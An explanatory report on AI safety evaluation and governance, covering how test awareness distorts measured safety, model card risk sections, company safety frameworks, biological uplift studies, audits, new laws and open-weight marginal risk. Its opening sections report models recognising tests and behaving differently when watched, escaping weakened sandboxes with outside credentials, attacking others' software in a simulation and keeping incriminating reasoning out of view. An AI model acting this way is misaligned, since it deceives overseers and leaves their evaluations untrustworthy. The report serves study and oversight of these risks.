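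Anthropic decided not to publish full results for its next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, from scenarios that tempted the model to commit blackmail or murder or to frame somebody for a crime. The company explained that Haiku had often recognised the scenarios as tests, and that Anthropic did not trust the results to represent behaviour in a real emergency (quoted by the programmer Willison, 2025). Withholding the full results was reasonable, but it left readers with less information about an extreme risk just as the model became harder to test.

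A model's ability to recognise tests can distort trends in measured safety. For example, a hypothetical model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it does not recognise as tests and never in those it does. If it recognises 30% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.7%. If its successor recognises 90%, the measured rate falls to 0.1%. The successor appears seven times safer, even though it is just as likely to misbehave when it does not recognise a test.

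This makes some recent improvements hard to interpret. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a sandbox (an enclosed environment meant to contain a program) that had been deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Its outputs also expressed suspicion of a test more often than those of other recent Claude models. Anthropic acknowledged that this made the model's behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

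A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make it look more dangerous. In the UK institute's simulation, Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and may have attacked other people's software because it thought nobody would be hurt. If so, the test overstated the danger. But the institute pointed out that models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before real security incidents. A model that attacks only targets it believes are fake is still dangerous if it can be wrong about them.

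Developers have tried to estimate how much models' awareness of being tested affects the results. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed this awareness 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is fairly good evidence that test awareness did not produce the whole improvement. However, OpenAI could have missed awareness that did not appear in the written reasoning. It also found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than earlier models and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

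Apollo Research tested Astra for deception over three days. The model voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% when it reasoned at greatest length. Apollo concluded that, given this level of awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

Anthropic also looks for awareness of being tested inside the network, where a model may represent a situation as a test without writing so. By this method, awareness influenced a concrete choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts from one automated audit, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result. Readers can't tell from the 43% figure whether to expect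 more or less misbehaviour in real use, or how much. Anthropic's separate *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Ordinary model cards

Most developers publish nothing comparable. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* examined Hugging Face in July 2024, when the platform held 765,973 models, of which 461,181 had a model card. It found sections on subjects such as risk, bias, limitations or misuse in 64,116 cards, but 54,448 of those cards (about 85%) had no substantive information about risk. In nearly all of the 54,448, the developer had left the template's placeholder text unchanged. The rest only referred readers to another model's card.

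That leaves 9,668 cards that describe risks, or about 2% of all the cards on the platform. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 2,672. Some of the warnings could apply to almost any model, such as the statement that a model "is not immune from issues that plague modern large language models". In a similar collection from October 2022, fewer than one in ten risk sections were empty, so the number of cards had grown faster than the amount of information in them.

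Many of these models are probably small experiments or modified versions of a well-known model, and their makers cannot hire 50 experts. The researchers suspect that developers of modified versions rely on the original model's risk section. This saves work, but modifying a model can change how it behaves, and the original developer has not tested the modified version.

The researchers also compared the risks in the cards with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm.

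| Kind of risk | Share of risks developers mentioned | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Failures and limited ability | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Misuse | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of autonomy | Under 1% | 2% |

The gap is largest for misuse. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents, including one in which criminals used faked videos to cheat immigrants to Canada out of thousands of dollars. Academic and industry lists of risks matched the incidents more closely, with 17% of their entries about misuse. Developers can observe wrong or biased answers when they test a model, but they seldom see what other people later do with its good answers.

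Limits in the comparison could account for part of the difference between 4% and 22%, though probably not all of it. The incident database covers every kind of AI, including warehouse robots, while most of the models on Hugging Face work with language. Journalists are also more likely to report a striking fraud than a gradual loss of privacy. And because the figures are shares, if developers wrote more about bias, the share for misuse would fall even if they wrote just as much about misuse as before.

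Even when developers mentioned misuse, they often left out who might do what. The card for one video model listed the risk that it "outputs realistic faces". *The AI Model Risk Catalog* recommends that an entry at least describe the situation in which harm could occur. For the video model, the entry might describe a criminal who fakes a call from a relative to ask for money. A company building on the model could then test for that specific misuse.

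## Company safety frameworks and the laws that now require them

A developer can report a model's dangers and still release it. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers use test results to help decide whether to continue training a model, whether to release it, and how closely to guard its weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since adopted such policies, called safety frameworks. The first were voluntary, but California now requires large developers to publish one. The European Union has a similar rule, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027.

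### From test results to decisions

Shevlane and colleagues were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or political disruption as serious as a war between states. They wanted developers to run two kinds of test. Dangerous-capability evaluations would test a model for nine abilities, including exploiting software flaws, manipulating people, helping to obtain weapons, and earning money to run copies of itself. Alignment evaluations would measure whether the model tended to use its abilities harmfully when nobody had asked it to, for instance by resisting shutdown.

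They also suggested a rule of thumb that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued the wrong goals. The developer then has to show that its safeguards would stop terrorists from using the model and that the model behaves as intended. It doesn't have to guess how many terrorists will try, which is usually the least reliable number in a risk estimate.

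Under this proposal, developers would begin before training a large model by examining smaller or earlier models for warning signs and forecasting what the larger one might do. They would then test the larger model at intervals during training. After a worrying result, they could pause, look for the cause, change the data or the training method, or settle for a weaker model. Shevlane and colleagues warned against fixes that only improve a model's score on the test. They also advised companies that might have to stop training to have other work ready for their computers and to avoid promising investors a release date.

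More people would gain access to the model as evidence of its safety accumulated. The model would stay the same throughout, unlike in the staged release of GPT-2.

Several of the paper's co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

### How the three frameworks work

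The frameworks follow roughly the same steps. A company picks a risk domain, such as biological weapons, works out a threat model for it, and derives a capability threshold from the threat model. It then evaluates how close its models are to the threshold. If a model reaches it, the company adds safeguards, and somebody with authority decides whether the safeguards are good enough to continue.

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026). OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework.

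| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned models in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
| Thresholds | Separate ones for known and novel weapons, and one for each other domain | "High" and "Critical" in every domain | "Critical" levels, with lower "tracked" levels in some domains |
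| Evaluation | Tests and other evidence, collected in a risk report every three to six months | Tests during development and before release | "Early warning" tests, with an alert set slightly below each critical level |
| Safeguards | Current protections for known weapons; for later thresholds, a case that the risk is contained | At High, before release; at Critical, during development too | Chosen for each case, with a recommended level of security |
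| Decision | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |

A company's choice of domains determines which dangers it looks for. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path to the harm, and tests must be able to measure progress along it. The harm must kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It must be one that nobody could have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Little of the discrimination described in the 2021 surveys would qualify, because it is usually less concentrated and people can often correct it. The companies also disagree about which severe harms need thresholds. For example, OpenAI and Google have thresholds for cyberattacks, while Anthropic's table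 of thresholds has none.

Google's alerts are meant to warn it before a model reaches the critical level, because a model can improve between full assessments. In April 2026, Google added tracked levels for harm that is significant but not severe, which call for proportionately lighter measures.

All three companies treat misuse as the work of hostile outsiders who try to get around safeguards. They train models to refuse, screen requests, verify some users, close accounts and pay people to find weaknesses. They also protect the model weights, because a thief could remove the safeguards and use the model's full capabilities.

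Misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, calls for different protections because the model may do damage inside the company before anyone outside can use it. Anthropic worries most about models that help build their successors. Such a model might manipulate a successor's training, or the evidence about its safety, in a way that permanently raises the odds of a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks developers should have to argue that their models will not do this. At first, developers may only need to argue that their models are not capable enough. As the models improve, the argument would also have to draw on monitoring, restrictions, and evidence about how the models tend to behave.

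Google tracks a capability level at which a model understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model undermining human control. Once a model reaches that level, Google periodically assesses its internal uses and may add monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI has no separate category for misalignment and treats it mainly as another way that the dangers it already tracks could arise. For example, a model that reaches High in cybersecurity might be able to defeat OpenAI's sandboxes and monitors, so it needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it widely in-house.

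### Biological misuse, step by step

Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because of what their models could do in biology. The usual threat model is a person or small group that wants to kill many people but lacks the skill. Scientific papers are public, but understanding them, choosing among methods and fixing mistakes take training that few such people have. A model that supplied some of this expertise could enable more people to carry out an attack.

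The threshold is therefore about uplift, which is how much better someone does with the model than without it. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it can give novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same person could have done using the tools of 2021. Anthropic has a similar threshold for people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI. OpenAI's and Google's baselines stay fixed, which is an advantage because if a company compared each model with the chatbots already on sale, the measured uplift could disappear even though the danger stayed the same.

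To measure uplift directly, researchers assign people at random to work with or without a model and have experts grade the results:

uplift = average result with the model − average result without it

In an early study, the research institute RAND asked 15 teams to plan a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. Experts found no statistically significant difference in how viable the two groups' plans were. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if the models made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 64% of the time. The models dated from the summer of 2023, so the result can't be applied to current ones.

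The study was also small, and small studies can easily miss a real effect. Suppose that 4% of novices would produce a workable plan using the internet and 8% would with a model. A company would want to know about a doubling like that if the attack could kill thousands. But with 50 people in each group, the researchers should expect about two successes without the model and four with it, a difference that could easily happen by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 550 people in each group.

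Studies also differ in their definition of a novice, their tasks and their scoring. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) proposes fixing these choices in advance. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) For biology, a participant must have passed at least one relevant college course but not completed a degree in the subject. Each scenario must be aimed at causing 100 or more casualties. Specialists who don't know which group a plan came from score its accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

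The researchers, most of them from Amazon, tried this on a model before its release, with three groups of participants. The first group planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. The other two groups worked only on the first day, one without the model and one with it. The researchers could then measure how much the model helped people starting from nothing and how much it helped people improve an existing plan.

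The first comparison is more convincing. People who revise a plan on a second day may improve it simply because they have had more time, and the study had no group that revised a plan without the model to show how much of the improvement came from the extra day.

Gupta and colleagues found that plans made with the model sometimes contained instructions that graders rated as equal to an expert's. But they confirmed material uplift, a statistically significant improvement of meaningful size, only for radiological weapons. A company that set its threshold by the quality of instructions could therefore reach a different conclusion from one that set it by uplift. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological weapons only as a subject for further research, and Anthropic's weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. One study of one company's model is not enough to show that they chose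 the wrong domains, but it is a reason to test outside the domains that seem most worrying.

Written plans leave out much of what makes a biological attack hard for a novice, such as manual skill and the experience to notice that a culture has gone wrong. A study that grades plans may therefore overstate the risk. It may also understate the risk, because participants have limited time and no real wish to succeed, so they may try less hard than an attacker would. Nobody knows which error is larger.

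Companies therefore tend to act before they have proof. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's models began to show advanced biological abilities in 2025, the company strengthened its safeguards without waiting for a definite finding. Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025. It describes them as filters that screen for dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, payments to people who find ways around the filters, intelligence on would-be attackers, and stronger security for the model weights.

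A company also has to decide which attackers its safeguards should stop. In the same month, Anthropic stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee set on stealing the model. It reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting answers from an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak that worked on every question than through theft. The argument is reasonable for a known weapon and an unskilled attacker, but weaker if a single buyer of stolen weights could do great damage. Google, by contrast, raised its recommended security for misuse thresholds in 2026 to cover insiders.

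The last step is deciding whether to release the model. Anthropic's September 2026 findings on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 put the model above the threshold for known weapons but below the one for novel weapons, so the company's policy allowed release with ASL-3 protections.

A model reaches the threshold for novel weapons if it lets a well-funded team do without the few specialists who can design such weapons. For such a model, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security strong enough to resist well-resourced attackers. Its own firm plan is only to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of request and to advise governments on detection and response. OpenAI's written rule is stricter. If a model reaches its Critical level, for example by being able to help an expert create a highly dangerous new biological threat, OpenAI must halt further development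 until it has specified adequate safeguards.

### When a model reached the Critical threshold

OpenAI had to apply that rule in August 2026, though for cyberattacks rather than biology. A model is Critical in this domain if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding it. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out for Astra, a model still in development. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and better protection of the weights.

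Eleven days later OpenAI described further measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It took them partly because agents running on a different model had broken into Hugging Face in July. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company had paused one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. A new monitoring system was meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring used about 20% extra computing.

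On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and described the safeguards for its release. OpenAI had not placed any earlier model at that level.

This is some of the best evidence that a framework can affect what a company does. The pauses delayed OpenAI's work, and the monitoring took computing power that it could have used for customers or research. But the breach probably accounts for part of the response, so nobody can tell how much the threshold would have achieved alone. OpenAI's 2025 framework also had not defined what would count as adequate at the Critical level. The company apparently had to set that standard when it already had a model that needed to meet it, which is when the temptation to set it low is greatest.

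### How specific the promises are

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, most of them taken from industries with long experience of managing risk, such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best practice of all twelve |
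|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing the process | 20% | 75% |

The last column is more informative than the low medians, which are to be expected when a young industry is compared with nuclear power. It shows that a company that copied the best of what its competitors had already promised would have scored 54% overall, three times the median, so most companies could do much better without inventing anything.

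Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody has yet identified. They test for the dangers on their lists and might miss new ones. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) noted in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations also do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues wanted companies to state this as a probability and a severity, such as a maximum yearly chance of an accident that kills a thousand people. They found words like "severe" and "acceptable" with no measurable conditions. Unless a company states its limit, outsiders can't tell whether it has exceeded or relaxed that limit.

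Stelling and colleagues graded whether the frameworks contained commitments, not how good those commitments were, and what a company does may differ from what it wrote. The scores also predate the 2026 revisions of Anthropic's and Google's frameworks. Still, if a framework is supposed to let others hold the company to its word, vague wording is itself a defect.

Companies reply that they can't be more exact yet. In 2024, Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance because fixed tests might miss a new danger or raise an alarm too early, and its best tests kept changing. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. The thresholds for automated AI research lend some support to the companies' reply. All three companies fear that models might speed up AI research so much that safety work could not keep pace, but they set different thresholds for this risk.

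Google asks whether progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". OpenAI has a numerical test: whether a model has helped produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and kept this up for several months. Anthropic looks for progress that has doubled in speed, plausibly because of AI. (Anthropic and OpenAI also have alternative tests based on whether models can do the work of researchers.)

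Doubling the speed of progress squares the yearly gain. If developers normally use three times as much computing each year and make their methods three times as efficient, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. At double speed, two such years fit into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Progress at three times its normal speed would meet Anthropic's test but not OpenAI's, and Google would have to decide whether "substantially" applied.

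A numerical threshold can still need interpretation. Anthropic changed the wording of this one in April 2026 and again in July. Among other things, it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI sped up research while other causes slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Because the threshold is exact, outsiders can see and dispute such a decision.

### Companies as their own judges

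In all three frameworks, the company runs the main tests, interprets the results and decides whether to proceed. It also loses money if it decides not to. Shevlane and colleagues considered internal testing irreplaceable because staff know the model's design and have more access to the model than outsiders do. Shevlane and colleagues also wanted external researchers and auditors involved.

Anthropic gives complete versions of its risk reports to at least 200 employees, accepts anonymous complaints, and promises to let outside reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company, criticise it in public. But it commits to seeking a full external review only if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one, or if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the report's public version leaves out important information.

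In October 2026, the evaluation group METR published a review of the misalignment section of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than their safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

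METR agreed that the risk was "low", but if the risk is low because models have limited ability, that conclusion will stop holding as they improve. Good safeguards might have carried over to the next model. The review is also direct evidence that access is valuable, because the withheld examples changed METR's opinion of the company's defences.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed making such access routine. They compared the process to a financial audit, in which an accountant sees confidential records and publishes an opinion. An AI auditor would examine a company's models, training, security and decision-making, and interview its staff. They defined four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They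 recommended the second level as a near-term goal for leading developers and acknowledged that the top two are not yet feasible.

An auditor that depends on its client's fees has a reason to be lenient, and a company could look for an auditor likely to approve its system. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a separate body to oversee the auditors. They also propose that an audit's conclusions expire when the system changes enough to undermine them. This is sensible, since a company may alter its model within weeks, but it would make auditing expensive and nearly continuous, and there are few qualified auditors so far.

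### Freedom to revise

Companies can change the safety policies they write for themselves. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Other companies made similar plans, and eight of the twelve policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* had conditions for halting development.

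In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that promise. It now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and no longer commits to following the industry-wide recommendations if others don't. Anthropic said the danger to society depends on all developers. It argued that if one careful company stopped development while the rest continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped could no longer do useful safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

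OpenAI had made comparable changes the year before. Its earlier rule was not to release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may release a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and left political uses to its terms of service. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, by the policy analyst behind ailabwatch, described the new version as clearer and much better on misalignment inside the company. But the post concluded that the new version "isn't much of a commitment" because the framework did not say how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

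Some revisions have made frameworks stricter. Google's first version covered biology, cyberattacks, autonomy and AI research. Its second, in February 2025, added measures against models that deceive their developers, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, and the 2026 version added the tracked levels and stronger security. Revisions can also correct early mistakes. Anthropic's original trigger for stronger safeguards included a basic ability to replicate autonomously, but the company later decided that this ability was not dangerous enough to justify those safeguards.

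The dispute is about whether competition justifies relaxing a promise. Anthropic is probably right that a pause by one company would do little good if its rivals carried on. But every developer can use the same argument, and if they all do, none will stop. Stelling and colleagues warned that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the whole industry. A promise to pause was also most useful to outsiders when it would be hardest to keep.

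Anthropic makes two conditional promises. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay as long as it needs to make a strong case for safety, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with similarly capable models have strong safety measures, it will match those measures or wait until it can. These promises would prevent some races, but Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition holds. It would prefer that independent bodies, ideally under national regulation, decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. Current laws only partly establish such a system.

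### What the law now requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks. Companies can show they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets certain criteria. Companies that don't sign must still fulfill their duties under the Act.

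California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

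| Law | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks; signatories give a framework to the AI Office | Duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Publish a framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Registration open; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
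| Illinois SB 315 | Duties similar to the other states', plus an annual independent audit | Signed in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |

These laws address the three objections unevenly. They make it harder for a company to abandon its framework altogether, and Illinois will add an outside assessor. They do less to prevent vagueness, and fining a company for breaking its own framework may even encourage it, because a company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less.

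Companies have also begun to describe how they meet their legal duties in documents separate from their voluntary policies. Anthropic covers SB 53 in a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices correspond to the requirements of California's law and the EU Code. A company may therefore be able to weaken its better-known voluntary policy without changing the document that regulators enforce.

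The legal document can also be broader than the company's own framework. OpenAI's legal document covers harmful manipulation, although the company had stopped tracking persuasion in its framework a year earlier. It also covers loss of control, which the framework treats only indirectly. The law seems to have led OpenAI to include these subjects after it had chosen not to cover them directly in its framework.

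## Marginal risk and the dispute over open-weight models

Many of the safeguards in company frameworks work only while the developer controls the model. A company that publishes the weights can no longer screen requests or close accounts, and people who download the model can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with a filter against sexual images. Users easily got around it, and pornography made with modified versions of the model spread online, some of it resembling real people who had not consented.

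By 2023, researchers were warning that open-weight models could help with misuse ranging from scams to biological weapons. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that most of this work had not shown how much the models would add to existing dangers. They called this added danger marginal risk and defined it relative to closed models or older technology such as web search. A minority of the 25 co-authors worked at Meta, Hugging Face or EleutherAI, which publish or host open-weight models.

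Kapoor and colleagues accepted that open-weight models differ from closed ones. More people can use them, customise them and run them on their own computers, and the developer cannot withdraw them or monitor their use. These properties bring benefits as well as risks. A hospital can use such a model without sending patient records to another company, and researchers can study its internal workings.

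### A phishing study in six steps

The framework draws on how computer-security specialists model threats. Among other cases, Kapoor and colleagues examined Julian Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing, in which a scammer sends a particular person an email that appears personal.

An assessor first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Hazell did this clearly, describing low-skilled criminals who plan a campaign and leave the writing to a language model. Second, the assessor establishes how much risk already exists without open models. Hazell gave examples of successful scams but did not estimate how much harm spear phishing already does. Third, the assessor examines existing defences. Email services filter suspicious messages and operating systems have their own protections, and both apply whether a person or a machine wrote the email. Hazell said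 little about how well these defences work.

The assessor can only then look for evidence of marginal risk, which here would mean evidence that open models help scammers get past those defences. Hazell offered none. In the fifth step, the assessor considers how easily defenders could respond to the new risk. Hazell discussed defences that use AI, but not whether anyone would need them. Finally, the assessor states the uncertainties and assumptions. Hazell assumed that existing defences would fail and that writing emails was a significant cost for scammers, but did not examine either assumption.

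The missing steps can change the answer completely. Marginal risk is a difference:

marginal risk = risk with the open model − risk without it

A hypothetical scammer writes 100 emails a day by hand. Filters stop 90% of them, and 5% of the people who receive one fall for it, so the scammer finds one victim every two days. With an open model, the scammer sends 2,000 emails a day and finds ten victims a day, so the marginal risk is 9.5 victims a day. But if the email service responds to the extra volume by blocking 99.5% of the emails, the scammer is back to one victim every two days and the marginal risk is zero. If the filters do not improve, but the scammer could have tricked a closed model into writing 1,500 emails a day, publishing the open model's weights adds 2.5 victims a day. The open model writes the same 2,000 emails in every case, so these outcomes cannot be distinguished by studying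 its writing alone.

### What the earlier studies left out

Kapoor and colleagues graded seven studies, one for each kind of misuse that they found writers associating with open models. They judged six incomplete.

| Step | Complete | Partial | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Existing risk | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Existing defences | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Evidence of marginal risk | 1 | 2 | 4 |
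| Ease of defence | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Uncertainties and assumptions | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The studies usually described a threat well but did not compare it with anything. A study of biological weapons, for example, did not consider whether people could find similar information online. The one complete study was about computer-generated child sexual abuse material. It found that less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums it examined was photorealistic and computer-generated, and it traced most of the computer-generated images to versions of Stable Diffusion.

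The seven studies were hand-picked, so they are not a survey of the field, and some were not designed to compare open models with anything else. Kapoor and colleagues said that an incomplete study could not establish an increased risk by itself, but was not necessarily flawed.

Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases and reached opposite conclusions. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found a considerable marginal risk. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but someone can fine-tune an open model on one person's likeness and share that model with others who have no technical skill. Some of these models run on a phone, so nobody can realistically stop them from spreading. The researchers thought it more practical to act against the distribution of the images and of models tailored to make them.

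They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models to find and fix the same flaws. They assumed that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best tools.

### Rising baselines, permanent releases and late evidence

An assessor who uses this framework has to choose a baseline, and the choice can hide a large total risk. If each new model adds 10% to the existing risk, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after 20 releases the risk is 6.7 times as large. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "a slippery slope" to justify an open-weight release by comparing it with the previous one. Ziosi and colleagues raised the same worry about shifting baselines, and Stelling and colleagues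 marked Google down because its framework allowed the company to justify a deployment on the grounds that it added little risk relative to competitors.

A fixed baseline, like the one behind OpenAI's thresholds, avoids this. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) goes further and starts each scenario, including one on phishing, with an estimate of the risk if attackers made no significant use of AI. But a developer can't use a fixed baseline to predict what its own decision will change. If people can already download an equally capable model, withholding another prevents little harm, as OpenAI discovered when others replicated GPT-2. Comparing a model with its rivals is a sound way to predict the effect of one release, but a poor way to decide how much total risk a society should accept.

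Releasing weights is also permanent. In 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence, and the weights quickly leaked. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an assessor has overlooked a form of misuse that would cost victims $100 million a year. If the developer offers the model through an API and stops the misuse after three months, the expected loss is 0.05 × $25 million, or $1.25 million. If the weights are public and criminals use them for three years, the expected loss is 0.05 × $300 million, or $15 million, twelve times as much for the same mistake. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can recall weights, but none of their six steps requires stronger evidence for that reason.

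That evidence may also come too late. Kapoor and colleagues could be confident about sexual images because people had been using open models to make them for about two years, and by then nobody could withdraw the models. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

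Kapoor and colleagues admitted other limits. Their framework does not weigh risks against benefits, and it covers only dangers people have already thought of. They also left out scenarios in which AI takes over. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains why such scenarios fit poorly: loss of control over AI has no baseline, unlike fraud, which people committed before language models existed.

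### Whether safety belongs to the model

Two of the co-authors, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, made a broader argument in March 2024. In Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property*, they objected to the assumption that a model is safe or unsafe in itself, which they saw behind red teaming, alignment research and proposals to restrict open models. They compared building a model that nobody could misuse to building "a computer that can’t be used for bad things".

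A phishing email, for example, can have the same text as a supplier's real email about an unpaid invoice. The two differ in who sends them and where their links lead, and the model that writes the text may have no information about either. The same difficulty arises with software flaws. Kapoor and colleagues gave ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 some code with a known flaw, and both identified it. A programmer who wants to fix a flaw and an attacker who wants to exploit it could make that request in the same words, so a model that refused the attacker would also refuse the programmer.

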